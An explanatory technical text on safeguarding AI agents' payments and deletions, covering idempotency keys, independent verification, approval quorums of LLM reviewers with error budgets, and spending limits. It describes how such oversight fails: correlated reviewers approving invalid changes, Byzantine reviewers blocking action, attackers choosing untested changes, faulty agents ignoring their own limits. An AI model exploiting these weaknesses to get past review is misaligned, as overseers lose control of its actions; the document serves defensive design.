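An idempotency key is a unique value that a client attaches to a request and reuses if it retries, so that the service can recognise the repeat. Under the draft standard by Jena and colleagues, a service that has already completed the request should not act again, and its response should be consistent with the completed request. If the first attempt is still running, the service should report a conflict. It should also reject a request that reuses a key with different contents, such as a new amount.

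The payment company Stripe's guide *Idempotent requests* explains that Stripe saves its first response to each key and returns it for later requests with that key, even if it was a server error. Stripe can delete keys once they are at least 24 hours old, and it treats a request that reuses a deleted key as new. An agent that resumes a failed task two days later might therefore pay again, even if it reuses the old key. Adyen, another payment company, also returns its first response when a client repeats a request that Adyen has already processed.

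The harness should create the key and save it before sending the request. If the model generates a new key for each attempt, the service treats the attempts as separate payments. Mansoor and colleagues calculate the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, the action's contents and a block of time. With one-hour blocks, a request at 10:59 and its retry at 11:01 would have different keys. Two intended payments of the same amount to the same supplier within the hour could also have the same key. A random key saved with each planned payment avoids both problems.

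Idempotency keys protect against lost messages only if the service honours them, and Jena and colleagues warn that a client can't assume this without knowing the service's rules. A faulty service can ignore the key and charge twice. A key also works only within one service, so sending a payment request with the same key to both Stripe and Adyen still produces two payments.

Repeating a request with the same idempotency key gives little new evidence about whether the action happened, since the service may just return its saved response. Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* recommends retrying until the request verifiably succeeds. If the tool may report false results, that verification has to come from a source other than the tool.

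### Checking through a separate path

If a payment tool falsely reports that it has paid, its status page may repeat the false report, so the harness should check the bank's own record or ask the supplier whether the money has arrived. After a deletion, the harness can list the remaining files with a different program that has read-only access. These checks only read information, so the harness can run several and vote on the results. Redundancy can therefore protect the information gathered before and after an action, while a single tool carries out the action once.

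The separate record may be slow to update. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments of $400 and loses the replies to 50 of them, of which 40 went through. Retrying all 50 without an idempotency key pays 40 bills twice, overpaying by $16,000. Never retrying leaves ten bills unpaid. Checking the bank record first avoids both mistakes if the record is up to date. But if it doesn't yet show four of the 40 completed payments, and the harness treats a missing entry as proof that no payment happened, it pays those four bills twice. The harness should treat a missing entry as "unknown" until the bank's normal processing time has passed.

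### Voting before the action

A check after the action can detect a wrong payment but may not get the money back. An approval quorum votes on the action beforehand. One agent proposes a change, several LLM reviewers examine it, and if enough of them approve, a gate carries it out a single time. The review is read-only, so it is safe to repeat.

*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, July 2026) describes how such a vote can go wrong even when the quorum is "honest", meaning only that its members follow the voting procedure. In the paper's example, an operator proposes giving write access to an account that can only read a production system. All the reviewers receive the same request and evidence, reply on time and sign their votes. Enough of them approve the change, but it breaks a rule meant to keep parts of the system separate.

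He and Yu prove that a rule that only counts reviewers' signed approvals cannot reliably block invalid changes unless something limits the reviewers' errors. The same approvals could appear for a valid change or an invalid one, so a gate that checks only the approvals must treat both alike. The gate needs further evidence, such as a trusted test of the change or a measured limit on how many reviewers make the same mistake.

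For the second option, suppose there are N reviewers, of whom at most f are Byzantine, and the gate requires q approvals. He and Yu add two error budgets for the remaining reviewers, who follow the rules but can misjudge a change:

- The **semantic-safety budget**, e, limits how many of them approve the same invalid change. The number exceeds e with probability at most δ.
- The **liveness budget**, u, limits how many of them fail to give a usable approval to a valid change, because they reject it, abstain, reply too late or return an answer that the gate can't match with the others. The number exceeds u with probability at most ε.

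The designer chooses δ and ε, which might each be 5 percent. The threshold q then has to meet three conditions:

q > f + e, 2q − N > f, and q ≤ N − f − u.

The first prevents an invalid change from passing, since at most f Byzantine reviewers and e mistaken ones will approve it. The second prevents two conflicting changes from both passing for the same step. Two groups of q reviewers share at least 2q − N members, and as in Castro and Liskov's protocol, this overlap must include a non-Byzantine reviewer. The third lets a valid change pass even if the Byzantine reviewers refuse to vote.

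He and Yu illustrate the conditions with invented budgets for two groups of seven reviewers, at most one of them Byzantine.

| | Seven copies of one model | Reviewers from three model families |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic-safety budget, e | 5 | 2 |
| Liveness budget, u | 2 | 1 |
| Approvals needed to stop an invalid change | 7 | 4 |
| Approvals needed to stop conflicting changes | 5 | 5 |
| Approvals that a valid change is sure to get | 4 | 5 |

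For the seven copies, an invalid change could receive 1 + 5 = 6 approvals, so the only safe threshold is seven. But a valid change is guaranteed only 7 − 1 − 2 = 4 approvals. The Byzantine reviewer can block every change by refusing to approve it, so the system is safe but may never act. For the mixed group, a threshold of five meets all three conditions.

Adding reviewers helps only if they don't add to the errors. With ten reviewers and the same budgets of 5 and 2, a threshold of seven would work. If the three new reviewers are also copies of the model and make the same mistake, e rises from 5 to 8. The safe threshold is then ten, but a valid change is still guaranteed only seven approvals. The benefit of adding reviewers therefore depends on what they share, as does He and Yu's earlier measure, the Structural Epistemic Cut.

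### Estimating the budgets

The conditions are reliable only if the values of e and u are accurate, and a designer has to estimate these from data. He and Yu propose giving the reviewers changes whose validity is already known, perhaps from executable tests. The designer counts the mistaken approvals for each invalid change and the missing approvals for each valid one. The designer then sets the budgets from the high end of these counts, because an average would hide the rare cases in which many reviewers fail together, and adds a margin for the limited sample.

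The estimates apply only to the kind of change in the sample. An attacker who knows which changes the designer tested can choose an unusual one, and a new model version or a different prompt can make the estimates out of date. He and Yu suggest that estimates typically expire after 30 days, or sooner if the models, prompts or tools change. Until the designer has new estimates, people can review the changes. He and Yu also mention a fallback threshold of N − f, but in the group of seven copies this is six, and an invalid change could also collect six approvals.

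The paper offers a mathematical model and a plan for calibrating it, but no results from real reviewers. He and Yu note that a few hundred examples can't support a claim that invalid changes pass only once in a million cases.

### Semantic Quorum Assurance

A month earlier, *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) had presented and tested a working approval quorum for changes to cloud systems. The proposing agent specifies the exact change and the conditions that must still hold afterwards, and attaches its evidence. The system then selects reviewers with different models and roles, such as security auditor or backup specialist. The reviewers work in isolation, and only the gate can make changes.

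The system gives each proposal a risk score based mainly on its most dangerous feature, so an irreversible deletion scores highly even if it affects little else. Missing or outdated evidence raises the score. Riskier changes need more support and a more varied group of reviewers. The system weights each approval by the reviewer's expertise and past reliability, and reviewers in critical roles can veto a change. Every signed vote refers to one exact proposal, its evidence and the current version of the system. If the system changes before the gate acts, the votes no longer count.

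He and Yu tested the method on invented scenarios, such as deleting files from a backup that turns out to be the only usable one. The table shows how often each method made the wrong decision.

| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| One agent reviewing its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Several reviewers using one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
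| Semantic Quorum Assurance | 0.3% | 3.1% |

A group of reviewers using one model did no better than a single agent at stopping unsafe changes. Removing the requirement for different models and roles raised the full method's rate of unsafe approvals to 6.9 percent, and removing the vetoes raised it to 3.7 percent. In a simulation where the reviewers' errors were perfectly correlated, the rate reached 8.4 percent.

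The 0.3 percent figure is about two approvals in 600 trials, five for each of 120 unsafe scenarios. He and Yu generated the scenarios from templates, and none involved financial transactions, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would protect payments. The median review time was 1.5 to 4.1 seconds, depending on the risk, which is acceptable for most payments and deletions.

Semantic Quorum Assurance limits the correlation between any two reviewers, but pairwise correlations don't determine how often a whole group fails together. The budgets in *The Honest Quorum Problem* measure group failure more directly. A designer could use Semantic Quorum Assurance to choose and isolate the reviewers, and use the budgets to test whether any threshold is both safe and achievable.

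### When neither copying nor voting works

Some actions can be performed by only one tool, and some proposals are too unusual for a designer to know how often reviewers will misjudge them. In either case, the designer can limit the damage from a wrong action.

The simplest way to protect an action is to make it reversible. Instead of deleting files, the agent can move them to an archive it has no permission to empty. It can save an email as a draft, or reserve money on a card without collecting it. For changes to software, He and Yu describe running the change on a temporary copy of the system and discarding the copy if the reviewers don't approve. Their design holds back anything that would affect the outside world, such as a call to another service, until the reviewers approve.

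A delay gives slower checks time to finish. If the harness holds each large payment until the next morning, it can compare the account number with the supplier's contract and get a second price. The delay is useful only if the payment can still be canceled and a check or a person examines it. It is a drawback when the action is urgent, such as closing a security hole.

Spending limits cap losses even when every check has failed. When a client can't be copied, Schneider recommends that the service restrict what each client may do, for example by letting it change only certain parts of a memory. A bank can similarly let an agent pay only approved suppliers. The limit should cover the total as well as each payment. A limit of $500 per payment still allows 100 payments of $400, or $40,000, while a daily limit of $2,000 stops the agent after five. A storage service can likewise limit how many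 files an agent deletes per hour. The bank or storage service should enforce the limit, since a faulty agent could ignore its own.

Limits don't help with a single email that discloses a secret, or with a necessary payment above the limit. Both need a person's confirmation, which works best when requests are rare. In their paper on Semantic Quorum Assurance, He and Yu warn that people who review dozens of harmless requests an hour start approving them carelessly. They also recommend an emergency override for when the quorum can't form, with strong authentication, a limit on how often people can use it, and a review afterwards.

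The person also needs information that didn't come through the agent. If the agent accepts a false invoice, its summary will show the false account number, and even a careful reader will approve the payment. Before paying $100,000 for 250 cameras, the person can call the supplier on a number from the signed contract and ask for the account details.
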